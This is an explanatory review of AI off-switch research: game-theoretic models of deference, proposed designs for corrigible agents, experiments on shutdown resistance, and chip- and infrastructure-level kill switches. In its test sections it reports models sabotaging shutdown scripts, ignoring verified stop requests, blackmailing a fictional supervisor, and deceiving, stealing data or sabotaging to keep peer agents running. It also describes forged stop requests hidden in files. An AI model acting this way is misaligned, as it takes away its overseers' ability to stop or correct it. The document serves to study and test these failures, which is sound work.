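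Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot considers possible. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows u allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. She therefore gets u or 0, whichever is greater, and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from deferring is the difference between this and the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

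Since max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least 0, its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. So Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could either help or do harm under the robot's beliefs.

Suppose the value u of the robot's action is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, a gain of 4. This gain comes entirely from the human's knowledge of whether the action is good. If a random power cut stopped the robot 40% of the time instead, waiting would have an expected value of only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

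People make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring to a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice. If she errs with probability e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The error rate e must be below 0.4 for this to be more than the 2 points from acting. The robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it always went ahead, so when the possible gain and loss are equal, it defers only to someone who would be wrong less often. If it were 95% sure the action was good, it would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. If it were certain, it would gain by bypassing the switch if she ever erred.

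Some machines should not let the person using them switch them off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off-switch. But the same calculation leads a robot that is confidently wrong to ignore a competent adult, and people most need to be able to stop that kind of robot. The design therefore depends on the robot's confidence being justified.

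Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it created, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. If the agent started drugging people, the programmers might hope to stop it by showing that they were unhappy. The agent would treat their unhappiness as information about which drugs work best and would still resist being turned off. An agent that is uncertain about the facts but certain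 about how to interpret them won't accept a correction to its interpretation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Ryan Carey's related criticism of the off-switch game, that a robot that starts with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality may refuse correction even though it is trying to serve her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn about u only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

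Later work has brought the game closer to how developers build AI systems. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot uses a machine-learning model to learn a person's values from the preferences she expresses. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if the model represents its own uncertainty, and even that is not always enough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point to a flaw in the data that developers use to train language models. Annotators usually have to pick the better of two answers, even when they find the two impossible to compare. They may then choose differently on different days, which makes them look less rational than they are and gives the system less reason to defer to them.

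### When the system knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot with the right goal may bypass a perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. The pair's score for running the code depends on both:

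| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from the question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it would average −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would average +2, so the pair averages 1 overall. They do better if the assistant asks only about modern code, which could crash her computer, and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst legacy code can do is fail harmlessly. The four equally likely cases then score +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4. So under the best policy for both of them, the assistant runs code without asking her half the time.

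Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. They also show that when she knows less than that, giving her more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. In the file example, the assistant could tell her which code it has. She could then make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. Full disclosure always lets the AI defer without loss, but a channel too narrow for full disclosure can reduce deference, because the pair may start using deference itself as a signal.

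*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) shows how an AI can signal its doubts through its choice of when to ask a human. If it asks only about proposals that it has reason to doubt, the human can treat a question as a warning. But if it asks about everything, she can't tell which proposals it doubts, and she may shut down a good one.

These results describe what works best for a human and an AI with identical interests. Someone who doubts that the two share the same interests might reasonably accept the lower score in exchange for always being asked. In the file example, they would give up 3/4 of a point.

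### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's theorems showed that an agent with complete preferences will often prefer a longer or a shorter run. He proposes giving up completeness, so that the agent has a preference between two outcomes only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. For example, his fact-finding agent would prefer 3 facts to 2 in a short run, and 5 facts to 4 in a long run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

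This is a preferential gap, not the exact indifference that compensation produces, so adding a fact to the long run doesn't make the agent prefer it.

Suppose blocking the shutdown button takes time, so an agent that does it finds one fact fewer. If the agent leaves the button alone, it finds 3 facts in a short run or 5 in a long one. Blocking the button makes a long run more likely, but the agent then finds only 2 facts in a short run or 4 in a long one. Because it does worse at either length and doesn't care how likely a long run is, it leaves the button alone. This relies on a further assumption about how the agent handles uncertainty, which is that it compares its options one run length at a time and ignores how likely each length is. Designers also need to specify what the agent should do when an action helps in long runs but hurts in short ones.

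A weakness this design shares with compensation is that it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. An agent that won't give up a single fact to block the button won't give one up to repair it either. And if the agent loses nothing by blocking the button, it has no reason not to.

Thornley and his co-authors developed a reward for training such agents. An agent goes through the same small environment several times and can make each run short or long. Its reward for a run is the share it collects of the maximum available at that length, reduced by a fixed fraction for each earlier run of the same length. With a reduction of 10%, a perfect short run earns 1 the first time, 0.9 the second and 0.81 the third. The agent therefore does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can in every run. In small simulated grids, agents trained this way chose between lengths almost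 at random and still gathered coins effectively. This suggests that they had no strong preference about length, but it doesn't show that a more capable agent would leave a real off-switch alone.

### Absolute priority for the stop command

As the earlier worked example showed, any finite penalty for disobeying a stop command fails if the task is valuable enough. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose that obeying a stop command should count for infinitely more than the task.

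They do this with a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words. Each option gets one score for obeying the stop command and another for the task. The agent compares the obedience scores first, and compares the task scores only if the obedience scores are equal. An option that scores 1 for obedience and 0 for the task therefore beats one that scores 0 and 1,000,000. Mathematicians call such a scale non-Archimedean. On an ordinary scale, enough small amounts add up to more than any large one, but here no amount of task success makes up for disobedience.

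The priority also has to depend on what the operator says. The agent must rank being off above staying on if she says "shut down", and the reverse if she tells it to keep running. Benavoli and colleagues show that an agent that adds a fixed value for shutdown to the value of its task can't be both useful and reliably stoppable. They concede that the conditional preference, though simple to state, is hard to learn from examples of human choices. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper about when people should check an AI's decisions, reports that another lexicographic scheme, by Nayebi, provably meets a set of criteria for corrigibility without needing the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

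If priority goes only to commands that the agent has already received, the agent may still gain by preventing a command from being sent. If priority goes to every future command too, the agent could spend all its time making sure that it would obey. Soares and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would waste valuable resources on checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

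Giving stop commands absolute priority also makes forged commands more dangerous. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid fake stop requests in files and query results that current models read while working. With no way to check where a request came from, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A developer who gave stop commands this priority would need to give the agent a reliable way to recognise its operator.

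### Agents whose goal is shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. This would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities, because an AI that worked out how to escape human control would press its own off-button instead of harming anyone.

An AI designed to want its own shutdown violates the condition that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Its operators would have to keep the shutdown button out of its reach to get any work from it, and it might then try to manipulate or threaten them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues raise this objection, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious. That seems plausible if pressing the button is always easier than causing harm. An AI that can't reach its button but can reach a company's payment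 system is a harder case, because threatening to misuse the system might be its quickest way to get someone to turn it off.

### Language models

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from proofs and toy problems, and researchers have hardly tried them on language models. The designs are hard to apply there partly because a language model has no separate score that a designer could edit after training. Compensation and lexicographic priority both assume something like such a score, so developers would have to turn them into training signals and hope the model learned the intended rule.

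Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, instead altered the internal activity of a very small language model while it was running, without changing its 0.8 billion weights. The model was given short scenarios and chose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. A separate classifier first labelled each scenario as concerning shutdown or not. If the scenario concerned shutdown and the model chose to keep the process running, the procedure pushed the activity in one layer in a direction that favoured stopping. It tried up to five strengths and used the weakest one that changed the answer.

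The validation and held-out tests contained 136 shutdown scenarios, each posed twice with the two options in opposite orders, so the model gave 272 answers. The procedure changed four of them, all in scenarios about shutting down the model itself, and each in only one of the two orders. It changed none of the answers to unrelated questions. The procedure did not intervene when the model already preferred to stop, so the 1.5% of answers that changed is not its success rate. Still, the effect is very small, and the model was only choosing between labelled answers, with no real process to stop.

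A less formal approach is to train models directly to defer. *The Veto Variable* attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the idea that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce corrigible systems that tend to stay corrigible. This suits language models much better than an editable score does, since developers already use rewards to shape how these models behave. But it relies on the kind of penalty that Soares and colleagues distrusted, and Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike tampering also apply. No theorem shows that it works, so developers can judge whether it has worked only by testing how their models behave.

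## What tests of current models show

Researchers test how models respond to shutdown in two main ways. Some give the model access to the shutdown mechanism and record whether the model interferes with it. Others ask the model to stop and record whether it obeys. Interference is the more serious failure, because an operator can still end the process of a model that only ignores a request. The two kinds of test produce very different numbers, so readers need to know which kind was used to interpret a headline figure.

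### A shutdown notice during an unfinished task

In September 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the best-known experiment on interference, which they revised in January 2026. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a notice that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

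Thorstad doesn't find this result surprising, because nobody had told the models in those runs to allow the shutdown, and they had no reason to think it would do more than interrupt their assignment. He is more interested in what happened when the researchers added an instruction to comply. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

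Six of the thirteen models still sometimes resisted shutdown after the simple instruction, according to ScienceAlert. It lists GPT-5 among them, so Thorstad's 0% is probably rounded or applies to only one version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the researchers explicitly told them to avoid it. Grok 3 and Grok 4 come from the same company, which suggests that one model's good behaviour doesn't reliably carry over to its successor.

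The researchers also moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and should carry more authority. Most of the models then became more likely to resist. This is a problem for companies that deploy agents, because they would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. He also points out, correctly, that most of the resistance after the added instruction came from one model, Grok 4. But the basic effect isn't confined to Palisade's own software. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a separately built version of the test, in which Palisade's original instructions also produced strong resistance.

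### Four explanations

Four explanations of such results are in circulation, and each predicts something different:

- **Self-preservation.** The model values its own continued operation. It should resist even when it has no work left, and resist harder if the shutdown is permanent.
- **Zeal for the task.** The model treats shutdown as an obstacle to finishing, as the instrumental argument predicts. It should comply once the task is done.
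- **Conflicting instructions.** The model has orders both to finish and to allow shutdown, and can't tell which comes first. A clear ranking should end the resistance.
- **Role-play.** The model picks up the cues of a familiar story about an AI under threat and continues the story. Resistance should depend on how dramatic the scene is.

Google DeepMind used its version of the maths test to try to distinguish between these explanations. Its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

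| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times in each of the last three conditions, and both complied every time. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the team accepts that more runs might produce some failures.

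The 7% looks worse than it is because the team counted anything other than going straight on to the shutdown as non-compliance, including saving work or submitting answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always referred to the need to finish the task or at least save its progress.

These results count heavily against a strong survival drive in the three models. A model that valued running for its own sake would have had the most reason to resist when told that its operators were about to wipe it. Compliance was already at 100% without the replacement notice, so the notice could not have raised it, and the results don't support Thorstad's description of the notice as another way of removing resistance by giving the models a reason for the shutdown. They show only that the threat didn't lower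 compliance once the instructions were clear.

Conflicting instructions explain the resistance less completely than the table suggests. Google DeepMind's team didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown the most. Palisade's clarified instructions also worked less well in the team's environment than the team's own wording. Google DeepMind takes this as further evidence that models are oversensitive to wording, and concludes that the danger here is accidents rather than models with their own agenda. It doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. An operator therefore has to find the right wording before an emergency, for a situation that nobody may have foreseen.

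A commenter thought the post had missed the point. He believed the models did work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers can patch such behaviours one at a time, but he expected the reasoning to grow stronger as they train models on longer tasks. One of the experimenters replied that a model can resist shutdown because it would stop the current task, without having a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought a general tendency was possible but no longer saw this experiment as evidence for it.

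The disagreement is less about the data than about what to expect from future models. Under the instrumental argument, a model doesn't need to value its own survival, because a strong drive to finish its task is enough to make an off-switch unreliable. But resistance is much less of a problem if it disappears when the operator states a priority, and the experiment can't show whether that will be true of more capable models.

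### Agents that protect other agents

A later study found interference even without a task to finish. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, released on 23 September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether AI agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. According to Financial Express, the agents did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents, averaged over 17 models, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The average may hide differences between models as wide as those between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

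The researchers, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, told the agents only to examine their environment, as etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) explains. They wanted to rule out the possibility that an agent would put a goal ahead of the shutdown. They then varied the circumstances:

- Interference became more common when the shutdown looked more final and when more agents took part.
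- An explicit prohibition reduced it but did not eliminate it.
- It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the others.
- It fell considerably across all models when the environment presented shutdown as routine.
- An unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but it rose again when carrying out the task would itself trigger the shutdown.

Role-play fits these results better than zeal for a task, self-preservation or commitment to a partner. Agents with nothing to do but look around found a companion about to disappear for good, and they interfered less when the scene was less dramatic or when they had something else to do. Zeal for a task can't explain interference by agents that have no task. Self-preservation doesn't fit well because the shutdown threatened a different agent, and a real commitment to keeping a partner running should survive the arrival of unrelated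 work. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) reports that the agents used emotional language, and its headline quotes Hagendorff as saying that they spoke of murder. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38% of runs, but the newspaper's summary gives that figure as a share of agents, and its headline refers to agents sabotaging their own shutdown.

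heise online's *AI models do not want to be switched off* supports a similar reading of earlier reports that models lie when threatened with shutdown. It attributes the behaviour at least partly to the way language models work, and cites examples collected by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who often warns against treating chatbots as human. Still, an agent that is only playing a part does as much damage as a sincere one if its tools are real.

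Other researchers have found the same tendency with different methods. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper about seven models by researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. Models deceived people, stole data and committed sabotage to keep other models from being turned off, behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a controlled experiment in which four models made decisions about shutdown. When the scenario involved only the model's own shutdown, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2%. When the scenario also included peer systems, those rates rose to 43% and 83%. The four models followed three patterns, one of which was full compliance.

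The Stuttgart and Oxford results are somewhat reassuring for a company whose agents always have unrelated work to do. But Fortune notes that many companies are starting to have one agent supervise others, and a supervising agent's task may well include shutting another agent down. Interference rose again in similar conditions, so it seems unwise to make one AI agent responsible for another's off-switch.

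### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod*, released by Biyani and colleagues in October 2026, uses recordings of ordinary programming work, whereas all of the experiments above use scenarios that researchers built around a shutdown. It cuts off a recording of an agent partway through a task, adds a request to stop and asks the model under test what it does next. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether it came from the trusted operator. After the check, the model still has to decide. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

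The recordings come from three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which has real software faults to repair; Terminal-Bench 2, which has command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which has sessions between developers and coding agents. Biyani and colleagues took 50 items from each and inserted each of six kinds of request at ten points in every recording. The requests included a plain order to stop, an emergency halt by a human overseer, and a warning that the agent had almost used up its budget. The researchers tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of tests on the first two collections without any way to verify the request.

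| Non-compliance (%) | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
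| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

With the check available, the models failed to comply, on average, in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Four of the seven models had rates of 1.1% or lower in all three collections. But Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop on SWE-chat, and Kimi with 7.4% of requests that cited a production incident. In all three collections, agents complied most often when told that their task had been cancelled, perhaps because this left them nothing to finish.

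Some agents carried on after learning that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses, or a little under 1% of all tests there, came after a successful check. These responses are the study's clearest evidence of resistance, because the agent had already confirmed who was asking. However, 18.5% of non-compliant SWE-chat responses look more like mistakes than resistance, because the agent agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but then chose the "postpone" action.

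The reasons that agents gave mostly concern the task or the sender. A separate model sorted the responses. Agents put the task first in 12% of non-compliant cases on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. In another 14% of the SWE-bench cases, they described the work as nearly finished, and non-compliance there rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% near the end. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry instead of stopping, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those cases came from Qwen, which rarely used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced a response, and in about half of the SWE-bench cases the agent gave none.

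Without the check, non-compliance rose for every model on at least one of the two collections. Part of this increase may be healthy caution about forgeries. Fable 5, which carried on in 23% of the Terminal-Bench tests, stopped for only one of 32 forged requests, and Qwen stopped for none. But in 77% of the non-compliant responses, the agent just kept working, without postponing or refusing the request, so it is often unclear whether it distrusted the message or disregarded it. The instructions that came with the check, which named the operator and explained how to stop, may also account for some of the improvement.

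Grok 4.6's 0.4% and the 92.6% that ScienceAlert gives for Grok 4 in the maths test come from tests too different to show that developers have fixed the problem. Grok 4 received a notice that carrying on would shut it down and could reach the shutdown mechanism, while Grok 4.6 received a direct request to stop and had no mechanism to tamper with. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score in their test. They also tested only goals that came with the task, so a model with hidden goals from its training might behave differently.

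### Knowing it is a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Google DeepMind used a model to search Gemini's reasoning for signs of this and had people check a sample of its classifications. Among the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases without the advance instruction and 89% with it. The second figure covers roughly 140 of 160 runs. In those runs, Gemini may have thought it was solving a puzzle about getting around a shutdown. If so, the test overstates how often it would resist a real one. The test could also understate this if a model complies because it suspects a safety test.

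ShutdownMod's recordings of real developers reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the shutdown request included, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of genuine use in a reference collection scored 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests seemed no more artificial than real work. The tested models might have judged the transcripts differently.

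The test that has attracted the most attention is also among the most contrived. According to LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in simulated firms, each as an email agent with a harmless goal such as promoting American manufacturing. Thorstad describes a version in which fictional emails revealed to Claude 4 that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. LawAI writes that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage "and even murder" to avoid replacement or shutdown. No real person was in danger, and the experimenters had designed the scenarios so that misconduct would serve the model's goal or keep it running. The test shows what models can do under such pressure, but it doesn't measure how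 often they would face it.

The blackmail result drew attention when Anthropic released the system card for Claude 4 in 2025. A system card is a developer's report on the tests of a new model, and it would be a natural place to publish a shutdown rate. Such reporting was still rare in 2026, at least for groups of agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticizes current evaluations for not measuring how agents behave together, and cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as an exception. Biyani and colleagues designed their method partly so that developers could screen agents before release and compare models over time.

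None of these experiments measures how often agents in real use resist a genuine order to stop. Financial Express makes this point about the Stuttgart and Oxford study, and it applies to the others too. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break out of a test and do real harm, though Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate. To do that, companies would have to count the stop orders they send and how many of them agents ignore, postpone or obstruct.

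Even low failure rates would matter at scale. If an operator sent 1,000 stop requests a day to agents that behaved like the average model on SWE-chat, the agents would fail to obey about 14. The number would be about 61 with Qwen and perhaps zero with Fable 5. An operator with a hard off-switch could still end those sessions, but only if somebody noticed which agents were still running.

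## What a switch can reach

A company that wants to stop an AI agent may control only part of it. The loop that carries out the agent's actions might run on the company's server, while the model runs in a developer's data centre, on chips rented from a cloud provider. The actions take effect somewhere else, for instance at a bank. Each firm can cut off only its own part. Perez warns that when control is divided like this, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

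The table lists the places where someone can intervene, from the inside outwards. The speeds are rough and assume that the person in charge has decided to act and knows what to stop.

| Place | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds | Other copies; actions already sent | The agent's unfinished work |
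| Accounts and permissions | Owners of the services the agent uses | Seconds to minutes per account | The agent itself; any access nobody knows about | People and programs sharing the same credentials |
| Customer access | The model's developer | Minutes to hours | The developer's internal use; copies held by others | Every customer's work with the model |
| Computing cluster | The developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Copies on other clusters | Other jobs on the cluster |
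| Chip | Whoever issues its licences | Hours to days, in the leading design | Chips without the switch | Everything else on the chip |
| Data centre | Its owner | At once, if backup power goes off too | Copies in other data centres | All other customers of the building |
| Network | The operator or network provider | Seconds to minutes | Processes on the near side of the cut | Legitimate traffic on the same connection |

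Most people picture the kind of shutdown in the first row, and many companies can't reliably do even that. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey comes from Kiteworks, which sells data-security software and so has some interest in a high number.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. It was responding to several incidents in which models had acted without approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice tells organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that lets them rapidly "pull the plug", as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. The NCSC doesn't think ending the agent's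 own processes will always be enough. Gulf News reports that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. This is sensible because an agent that can't reach a model can't choose its next action. Breaking the link also stops any undiscovered copies of the agent that depend on it.

Revoking an agent's credentials for a service leaves the agent running but unable to use that service. Operators can miss credentials if their list of what the agent can access is incomplete, which is one reason for the NCSC's advice to give agents only the access their tasks require. An agent with less access can do less damage, and its access is quicker to revoke.

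Withdrawing a model from customers is fast but crude. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Such a withdrawal doesn't reach models that a developer uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones.

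Cloud providers can suspend a customer's account, limit its share of the chips or refuse to run a particular model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this control as ready to use today, since providers already use it routinely. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a company that owns its chips has no provider to cut it off.

Engineers built AI services to keep running if someone cuts the power to a data centre. Developers spread their systems over many data centres around the world, and these have backup systems to preserve work during an outage, as The Indian Express (2026) points out.

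### Switches built into chips

Some researchers would put the switch in the chip itself, so that it works wherever the chip ends up. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, has published what Ansari considers the most detailed design. Petrie's chip does not wait for an "off" signal, because nobody can reliably send one to a stolen chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. It stops unless it keeps receiving permission, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. It works as follows:

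1. Thousands of small circuits on the chip, which Petrie calls security blocks, each generate a random number.
2. The chip's owner passes these numbers to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for each number.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance.
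5. The allowance falls by one with each operation and starts from zero whenever the chip powers up. At zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as addition or routing data.

Each licence fits only one random number, so nobody can use it twice. The chip contains no secret worth stealing, since the public key can check licences but can't create them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them, and so would lack the attacker's usual advantage in computer security, which is having to succeed only once.

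The design is slow to stop a chip, however, because an authoriser can only withhold the next licence and wait for the current one to run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. If licences last three days and an agent starts attacking other systems an hour after a renewal, it has almost three days left. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but would also let a brief network failure halt a working data centre. Since the allowance counts operations, not hours, a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could make a three-day licence last a month.

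These delays matter less for Petrie's main purpose, which is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more stolen or smuggled chips. The switch is poorly suited to stopping an agent that is misbehaving now in a licensed data centre. It also can't stop only one model, because withholding the licence stops everything on the chip.

Nobody has built such a switch yet. Ansari sorted 20 hardware controls into four levels of readiness and placed chip off-switches in the third, for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. Older chips would keep running without a switch during those five and a half to eight years.

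Some versions are quicker and weaker. Petrie had earlier proposed one that runs on security hardware already in chips, but a skilled attacker might defeat it at a single point. The research organisation RAND has described a scheme in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. Ansari reports that the scheme resembles a product Intel already sells, which unlocks chip features for a fee. Even a mature hardware switch would not replace the other controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares Ansari's list with 20 controls that act on models in use and finds no direct hardware substitute for eight of them.

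### The switch as a target

A switch that can stop millions of chips is worth attacking. Petrie warns that a thief who copied the authoriser's secret keys could license any chip, and that a saboteur who destroyed every copy would disable the chips for good. Keeping backup keys in several places protects against sabotage but gives thieves more places to try. Petrie would also require several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use the switch to shut off other AI systems.

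The chip maker Nvidia rejects building kill switches into chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, Reber, lists CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its chips, so a mistaken or malicious stop could affect much more than chatbots. Reber calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

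Nvidia had a commercial reason to be emphatic. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, Reber was answering China's internet regulator, which claimed that Nvidia's H20 chips contained a remote switch and demanded documents about it. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centres, and few Chinese buyers would want a chip that someone in Washington could turn off. Ansari also thinks the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely is political, because whoever could do this would have leverage over every country that depended on the chips.

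The scanner and radar examples are less persuasive against Petrie's proposal, which concerns chips built for AI work, and lawmakers could exempt other chips. The parking-brake comparison correctly describes who would be in control, but the switch is meant to work that way, because it couldn't stop users who can override it. Nvidia's security argument is stronger, because every data centre would depend on a single licensing system, and a failure that outlasted the licences would stop them all.

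### Copies out of reach

All of these controls require someone to find the running copy. When a model's weights are open, the developer's switch has no effect on the copies that other people run. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question how widely AI can spread before an off-switch becomes infeasible.

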